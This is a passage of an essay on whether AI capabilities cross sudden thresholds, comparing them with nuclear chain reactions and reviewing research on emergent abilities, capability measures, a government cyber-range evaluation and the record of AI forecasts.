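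Large jumps and important inventions did not always coincide. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, but it ran at a loss for years, and apparently no one built a larger ship for forty years. Penicillin caused no jump in the US trend for syphilis deaths. Jumps were also much more common in trends for particular product features, such as ship size, than in the study's other trends. Including smaller and less certain jumps, the product feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the others.

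Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012. Grace noted that two trends aren't very many, and both ended before large language models became widely used.

Some of the jumps happened because a steadily rising quantity passed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this made no difference to the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 the first non-stop flight crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957. A missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent, so the first successful one was bound to be far faster than any aircraft. Grace thinks people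 watching the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted the jump. They could have measured that speed before it reached the threshold, as Fermi's group did with k.

### Two jumps with different causes

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, separates two sudden changes in the history of nuclear weapons that are easy to mix up. One is the leap in explosive power per kilogram in 1945. The other happens in a single pile of uranium, which does very little as people add material until k passes 1, and then reacts far faster than they assembled it.

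Grace attributes the leap of 1945 to the fact that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and people had no energy source in between. She points out that older explosives also worked by chemical chain reactions, so chain reactions themselves were not new. AI Impacts adds that nuclear fuel exceeds chemical fuel by a similarly enormous margin, even though someone who burns fuel for power is not trying to make it explode.

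She also considers whether the threshold could have caused the historical leap by ruling out small, feeble nuclear weapons. Without it, people might have built slightly better explosives first and improved them gradually. She answers that nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if nuclear weapons had improved smoothly over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The threshold can therefore explain only a tiny part of the leap.

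This is convincing if we take the date of the discovery as given, but the threshold may also have delayed the discovery. If uranium had released noticeable energy at any value of k, miners or chemists might have found it long before 1938, and progress might have been slower and steadier. Grace does not consider this possibility in her post. In 2020 she still listed the threshold among four features that might be related to the leap, along with the new source of energy, the huge investment and the late understanding of what was possible.

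The two changes would support different claims about AI. A counterpart to the leap of 1945 would be a new source of ability far more powerful than the existing ones, with nothing in between. Grace saw no obvious candidate. A counterpart to the pile would be an AI system that improves itself, with each improvement leading to more, and this is how she understands Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy.

It is a mistake to argue that because nuclear weapons arrived suddenly and depend on a chain reaction, self-improving AI will arrive just as suddenly. That argument uses the 7,000-year leap as evidence about the chain reaction, which did not cause the leap. AI Impacts observes that people sometimes make the first half of this mistake, considering a discontinuity especially plausible in the nuclear case because of the threshold. Grace warns readers who only vaguely remember that AI is supposed to resemble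 nuclear weapons not to infer that AI is especially likely to be abrupt.

The same confusion can mislead sceptics. Smooth progress in chess programs, or the rarity of large jumps in general, does not rule out an AI system passing a threshold like the one in a pile. The values of k that Fermi's group measured between autumn 1941 and November 1942 rose from 0.87 to 1.039 in fairly small steps. A chart of those values would have shown no discontinuity, although crossing 1 made a self-sustaining reaction possible.

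Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay is about what people expected, so it does not depend on either kind of jump. A technology that improves gradually can still surprise outsiders who don't know about the improvements.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, also keeps the two separate, since it uses only the behaviour of a single pile. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the Chicago experiment was safe because Fermi understood the reaction and stopped where he had planned to. They write that nobody understands AI nearly as well, and that at some unknown point continued development will lead to a far worse disaster. Their comparison is a good reason not to assume that safe results will continue, because a pile above the threshold does not behave like the smaller ones below it. It is weaker evidence that AI has such a threshold, because Fermi had an accepted theory that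 placed the threshold at k = 1, and the supplement offers no corresponding quantity for AI.

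## Whether AI capabilities have thresholds, and what can be measured below them

Experiments can help show whether AI capabilities have thresholds. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether language models, AI systems trained to predict text, gain some abilities suddenly as they get larger, or whether the gains only look sudden because of how people score the models.

### The claim of 2022

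By 2022 developers knew that a model's general skill at predicting text improves smoothly with more training. This trend, called a scaling law, had held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Performance on individual tasks improved less smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models.

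"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation. Scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Google's LaMDA models began to succeed on the same test only at about 10²³ operations.

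In another test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design was at fault. PaLM, which Google later trained with broadly the same design and about eight times the computation, did clearly better. Blaming GPT-3's design was a bit like blaming the uranium when a pile fails only because it is too small.

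But Wei and colleagues did not think each ability had a fixed critical size, since better training data might produce it in a smaller model. In one of their examples, training to follow written instructions made models with up to 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks and helped only those with around 100 billion. Another group soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design. A threshold such as 10²³ operations can therefore change with the training data and model design, unlike the critical value k = 1.

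### The reply of 2023

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for getting closer to the right answer. One gives a point only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option in a multiple-choice question highest.

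"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only perfect answers counted, scores jumped sharply as the models got larger. Scoring the same answers by the number of wrong digits showed smooth improvement with size. On a much larger set of questions, even the smallest models answered correctly more often than chance. The earlier tests had been too short to tell a very low success rate from zero.

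Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. They still thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where an answer has no steps to get partly right. But when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results by how much probability the model gave to each option, the jumps disappeared.

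They had good evidence that many abilities don't come from nowhere. It is less clear that this makes the abilities predictable, since they chose the finer measures after the larger models had already succeeded. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, a 2025 review, says the dispute is also about what a score means for mastery of the task. (The review has a point, since an accountant has little use for a sum with only one wrong digit.)

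### A task of 100 steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and each step has the same chance of success regardless of the others. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the task 0.6 percent of the time (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006). At 99 percent per step it finishes 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 90 percent of the time.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
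|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A fall from 50 mistakes per 1,000 steps to 10 and then to 1 is good but unsurprising progress, yet it can turn a useless system into one that usually finishes the task. When the system succeeds 0.6 percent of the time, a person has to do the job or check every step, but at 90 percent they can hand it over and deal with the occasional failure. The same is true of harmful tasks, so safeguards that seemed unnecessary for one model may be urgent for the next.

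This threshold is milder than the one in a uranium pile. A chain reaction cannot sustain itself at a k of 0.99, but a model with 95 percent reliability per step will still finish a 100-step task about once in 170 attempts. The reliability needed for likely success also depends on the task's length. To finish half the time, a model needs about 93.3 percent reliability per step for 10 steps, 99.3 percent for 100 and 99.93 percent for 1,000.

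On real tasks, a model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the table's figures. Average reliability can also be misleading, because a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail at the same step every time, however reliable it is elsewhere.

### Jumps that a finer score does not remove

Some later experiments found abrupt changes in the models themselves. Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared models of the same size that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. On many tasks, each model either succeeded reliably or failed entirely, and larger models were more likely to succeed. The average score across many such models would rise smoothly with size, even though almost no individual model had an intermediate score.

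*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, through training, with ten random starts for each size. An ability appeared suddenly, at an unpredictable point, when a model learned the attention pattern the task required, meaning which earlier words to draw on. The largest GPT-3 model has more than 400 times as many parameters as the biggest of these models, so the abilities of current systems may not arise the same way. But the result makes it hard to attribute every jump in ability to the scoring method.

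Researchers have also tested whether small models can be used to predict what larger ones will do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published data on how a model's skill at predicting text relates to its performance on particular tasks. After a suitable transformation, a linear law fitted closely in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

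Others have been more successful. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a law that predicts accuracy on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, directly from the computation used in training. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) cites Owen's earlier finding that scores on two large benchmarks followed an S-shaped curve and that predictions improved as more models were included in the fit. Both benchmarks combine many tasks, so an unexpected result on one task has little effect on the total score.

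These findings are compatible with Lourie and colleagues' result. A law can work well for one family of models and one kind of training but fail when either changes. This makes forecasting difficult because developers change both all the time. An October 2026 overview, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### A network that fell all at once

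In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported an unusually clean jump in capability. It tested whether three OpenAI models could break into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12.

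The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said they had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages, they can't easily explain the gap between the models.

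A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that the component skills changed much less. It compared the same older model with GPT-6 Astra on individual tasks. The success rate rose from 94 to 100 percent in one category, from 85 to 100 percent in another, and from 51 to 52 percent in a third. This is roughly what we would expect from the 100-step example, but it isn't proof, because Irregular used different tasks and a score of 100 percent doesn't measure how far a model's ability exceeds what the tasks require.

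Results on easier networks were also some warning. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. If all the steps had been equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from about 96 to 98 percent would have been enough to produce this improvement. Anyone who saw these results could reasonably have expected models to break into harder networks eventually, but would have had little idea when.

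The jump may also look sharper than it was because AISI tested only three models. A model with abilities between those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra might have broken in on half its attempts. Performance also kept improving after the success rate had reached 100 percent and could rise no further. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

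The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, was much steadier over this period. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen linearly by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend. The five-point gap equals about four months of progress at the usual pace. Nobody could have predicted from the index that a network that had withstood one OpenAI model would fail to withstand the next.

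The steady index is consistent with the sudden result. The index treats a model's score on any one benchmark as an S-shaped curve, which stays low while the benchmark is too hard for the model and climbs steeply once the model's ability roughly matches the benchmark's difficulty. The index can therefore rise steadily while individual benchmarks go, one after another, from nearly impossible to nearly solved.

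### How companies set their thresholds

OpenAI had a threshold for this kind of ability before AISI ran its test. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". After preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for that model.

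"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard when a test may miss an ability, because it doesn't require proof of danger before a company acts. But the definition leaves a lot to judgment. AISI thought its results supported the Critical rating, while Irregular reported that the abilities it saw in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both may be right about what they tested. If so, whether the model crossed the threshold depends partly on what counts as hardened.

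Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tried to leave a margin before their thresholds. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better methods) of the last one assessed, or after six months of other improvements. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" to raise an alert before a model reached one of its thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. It aimed to run these evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training.

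Testing at these intervals is the companies' nearest equivalent to Fermi's counting of neutrons as the pile grew. It works if a model shows some sign of an ability before fully acquiring it, and if the tests are sensitive enough to detect that sign. On the test of word meanings, PaLM went from about chance to clear success with roughly ten times the computation. Assessments at every fourfold or sixfold increase in computation would have fallen between those two models only once, and an assessment that counted only clear successes might have found nothing.

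### Candidates for the part of k

Forecasters have proposed several numbers that might do for AI what k did for Fermi's group. A useful one would have to measure how close the best models are to a particular ability before any model has it.

**Pretraining loss** measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and usually largest stage of its training. It falls smoothly, even while scores on a hard task are still near zero, and developers can measure it in small models. Du and colleagues proposed defining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

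OpenAI probably made the best advance prediction of this kind. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems, a useful skill, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But smaller models could already solve these problems sometimes, which made the forecast easier than predicting an ability that no model has shown. When Wei and colleagues looked at loss on their six tasks, they found progress that the scores did not show, but they could not predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply.

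*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to ability across different model sizes and designs, as long as the training data stay the same. Rival companies use different data, so their losses are hard to compare. Pretraining loss is also measured before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers and has produced much recent progress. It is therefore hard to use the unusually fast fall in loss that OpenAI reported in November 2026 to predict when any given ability will appear.

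**Success over many attempts** is the candidate most like a neutron count below the threshold, because it measures the outcome itself while the outcome is still rare. A model that finishes a task once in 170 attempts already has the ability in a weak form, and a tester who runs enough attempts can find it. Schaeffer and colleagues used this measure to find arithmetic ability in models that seemed to have none, though only after larger models had clearly shown it. The 2025 paper on downstream metrics also gives a formula for how the success rate on programming tasks rises with repeated attempts.

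Cost is the main difficulty. If a model succeeds 0.6 percent of the time, a tester needs about 500 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. At GPT-6 Astra's median of $429 per attempt on Zero Energy, 500 attempts would cost over $200,000 for one model on one network. A handful of failures also wouldn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was close to breaking in or lacked something it needed.

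In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure of capability based on task length. METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of five hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year.

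*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why METR's time horizon has become hard to use. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do nearly every task in the test. Cotra's forecast from the trend looked far too low within two months. METR added longer tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

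A long horizon in software is also weak evidence about other work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google had observed in their own daily work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 and 41 times longer. The companies' tasks are messier than METR's and nobody timed people on them in the same way, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but a gap that size is a good reason not to read a horizon as a forecast of how a model will do in any particular job.

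The Epoch Capabilities Index is a composite that smooths out the quirks of single benchmarks and ranks models well. It has also shown a general acceleration. Epoch AI found that the rate of progress on the index nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that either measure can support claims about how fast AI is improving. He compares the index to IQ. Both rank people or models sensibly, but the distance between scores depends on statistical assumptions, such as the exact shape of the S-curve. Benchmark developers also choose tasks that current models can nearly do, so the tests change along with the models. The change of pace in 2024 might therefore be a measurement artefact that both series share. Lewis points out that if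 the time horizon were a true scale of ability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI.

That criticism is strong against claims that AI became twice as capable in a year. It is weaker against forecasts of a particular ability, which need only a stable relation between the index and that ability. Such a relation may exist for well-studied benchmarks, but for something like Zero Energy, nobody had published a score at which the network was expected to be compromised.

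### No theory of the critical value

Unlike Fermi's group, AI researchers have no accepted theory for predicting the loss, time horizon or index score at which a given ability will appear. They could measure all three perfectly and still not know where the threshold is. Lewis suggests that researchers may be waiting for something like thermodynamics, which turned temperature from a rough sense of hot and cold into a quantity with a well-defined scale.

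An observed pattern could partly replace a theory. If every model below a certain loss had some ability, developers could watch for that value in later models, at least while the training data stayed the same. But they could find the value only after a model had passed it. AISI now knows that a model scoring 169 on Epoch's index can break into Zero Energy. When the institute builds a harder network, it won't be able to predict from that score how long it will be before a model can break into the new one.

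## How forecasts of AI thresholds have fared

Without a theory of where AI thresholds lie, forecasters rely on trends and judgment. Since 2022 several organisations have collected their predictions, each with a precise question and a date so that others can score it. These predictions are better evidence than a list of famous mistakes, because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew which forecasts would fail.

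### Forecasts that came out too late

In 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made predictions about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were experts on those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events of all kinds. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), one way to qualify as a superforecaster is to finish a year of a US intelligence forecasting tournament in the top 2 percent.

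The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The biggest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of very hard problems for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent. Both groups also underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across the four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

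The four surprises look much worse than Fermi's ten percent estimate, which was hard to fault on a single outcome, but they are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. All four depended on how quickly AI models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that once would have missed every time.

The exact year of the gold medal was also partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the winning models, from Google and OpenAI, solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the exam had included one more problem that hard, the same models would have missed gold, and the 2022 forecasts would have seemed more accurate for another year.

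Later forecasts were much closer. By the end of 2024, users of the forecasting website Metaculus had given a median answer of November 2025 to the question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*. Only 15 people had answered, but they had seen two more years of progress.

Experts did worse at forecasting AI performance on a test of working out what has gone wrong in virology experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists. Most expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

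The error mattered because the experts had made a second forecast that depended on this one. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, but at 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team. By their own estimates, the risk was already five times their baseline. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers compared AI models with virologists only after seeing how much weight the experts put on the result. An earlier test would have given the experts a measurement to start from.

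The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports two forecasts of when AI will match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen was much closer, since the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. One reader had complained that such comparisons set a single model against the median of a group. That is a hard standard, because taking the median in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters.

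### Forecasts that came out too early

The founders of AI research made the opposite mistake. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. When the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as important. An automated prover settled an open problem in algebra in 1996, almost thirty years after the predicted date, but AI did not prove any of the most famous conjectures until 2026, almost sixty years after it. In 1965 Simon went further and predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

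Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals were still training radiologists five years later. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year, but it had none at the end of 2020.

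These failures are as hand-picked as the stories about Rutherford and Fermi, but some scored forecasts were too optimistic as well.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes an experiment by Active Site, a non-profit, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks in molecular biology. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. Before the results came in, 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would finish all three tasks. Their median forecasts were 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it.

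The actual figures were 6.6 percent without AI and 5.2 percent with it, or about five people and four people. With so few people, a modest benefit from AI is still possible. But 27 percent would have meant about twenty people, so the forecast was clearly too high.

The virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The superforecasters forecast 8 and 16 percent. The virologists greatly overestimated what beginners could do with the internet alone, so most of their error had little to do with AI.

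After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the experiment in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. The revised forecast assumes slow progress and relies heavily on one result from models that are already old, so it may be as far off as the original.

### A year of predictions, scored

In a broader test around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people of where AI would stand a year later. The respondents were unusually bullish, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The benchmark starting scores below include early o3 results where these existed, though some respondents had not seen those results.

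| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
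| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents did fairly well on benchmarks. They were almost exactly right on two of the five, too low on two and too high on one. A one-year forecast is much easier than a three-year one, so this doesn't mean they were better forecasters than the 2022 participants.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions was almost unrelated to views about long-term risks. Predicting next year's benchmark scores well is therefore not yet much reason to trust someone's forecasts for 2050.

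### Which way the errors lean

Forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too low than too high, but forecasters don't underestimate every technology. In the 2022 tournament, climate experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, and it cost $7.50. Progress in those fields requires new plants and cheaper equipment, whereas a benchmark score can rise as soon as a developer trains a better model.

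Forecasts about what AI does outside tests have been both too high and too low. Musk, Hinton and the forecasters in the laboratory study expected too much, and others overestimated how much AI would worry the public. Forecasts of revenue were far too low. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Revenue is an exception to that pattern, because customers were spending 4.8 times as much at the end of 2025 as a year earlier.

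In biology, the direction of forecasters' errors depended on the question. Their forecasts were years too late for a written test and several times too high for novices in a laboratory. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. These results are compatible because a model can give expert answers that a beginner lacks the manual skill to use, and a company may raise its rating as a precaution before anyone has measured a real effect.

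### Old mistakes in new forecasts

The 2022 tournament is the closest parallel to the mistake of treating Rutherford's remark about accelerators as a forecast. Language models were poor at mathematics in 2022, and much of their later improvement came from rewarding them for correct answers, which developers did on a large scale only after the tournament. The organisers had asked when AI would reach the threshold, so the participants, unlike Rutherford, had to allow for methods that nobody had tried.

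The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' total was closer to $6.4 billion, and many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the newer figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than a quarter of the shortfall. The rest came from assuming the usual growth rate in a year when revenue grew much faster.

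The virology forecast is more like Bohr's dismissal of uranium separation in 1939, which he made without estimating how much uranium a bomb needed. The experts of 2025 likewise predicted when models would reach a test result without a measurement of how close the models already were. Nobody was keeping this number secret, whereas the values of k were secret during the war.

Hinton chose the wrong reference class. He treated radiology as another case of image recognition, which AI already did very well, but radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Admiral Leahy made a similar mistake when he judged the atomic bomb by his experience with ordinary explosives.

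Musk's forecast has more in common with Soddy's confidence in atomic energy. Both men were right that the technology was possible, but neither had a good measure of how far away it was. Tesla's cars could already drive themselves much of the time, but a driverless taxi has to handle nearly every situation. Like the 100-step task, it depends on a level of reliability that is hard to judge from ordinary successes.

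Vague wording is still common in AI forecasts. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, Hamel and Zanini (2026) complain of relentless proclamations, including that artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2027. Nobody can score that claim until the person making it says what would count as artificial general intelligence.

Stricter wording helps but does not remove the need for judgment. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviews a prediction about games that AI can make from a one-paragraph request. Two AI models judged the prediction had probably come true early, because people were selling games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected most of those games had needed more human work than the prediction allowed.

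### Where expectations stand

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy experts, technical staff at AI companies and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them when artificial general intelligence would arrive. It defined this as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

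Those dates are conditional on more than half of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists. Both groups gave this a median probability of 80 percent. An expert who gave the median answers would therefore put the chance at about 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and about 60 percent by 2065, with even odds at some date in between. A headline of "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their confidence.

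Questions about what a panel will conclude are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its post on the first LEAP survey, after the blogger titotal explained an error involving such a question.

The panel's short-range forecasts already look too cautious. The panel forecast METR's time horizon, at an 80 percent success rate, for the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

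The experts expected a model to reach eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the 80 percent horizon grows as fast as the 50 percent one has, at a little less than two doublings a year, a model will reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown, and they allowed little chance that they were wrong. However, METR has difficulty measuring long tasks, so any such date is uncertain.

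Forecasts of general AI have mostly moved earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five groups of experts and finds that every group shortened its estimates in recent years, and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group known for short timelines, moves the group's dates slightly earlier again. It is sensible to revise a forecast on new evidence, but a forecaster who expects to move the date earlier again next year should move it now. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters have updated too slowly.

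### What insiders know

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's surveys of August 2026, 91 percent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The surveys sampled 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research. When the pollsters asked another sample of adults in September, 44 percent expected this.

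These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, so they may exaggerate the disagreement. The shares could differ this much even if nearly all the staff thought such a discovery slightly more likely than not and most of the public thought it slightly less likely. But answers to a second question suggest that the gap is real. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their own work by 2030, while employed Americans expected it to be able to do 28 percent of theirs.

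Insiders sometimes know things that outsiders can't. The models that won gold at the 2025 Olympiad were experimental and unreleased. In the same month, the prediction market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "no". Someone who could test only public models would have concluded that AI was still short of the gold-medal standard when two companies had already passed it.

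Insiders also use AI much more intensively. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as its employees. Fifty-nine percent of staff said that AI cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work. This experience is evidence, but it comes from a company that has arranged its work around AI, and other workplaces may not get the same results.

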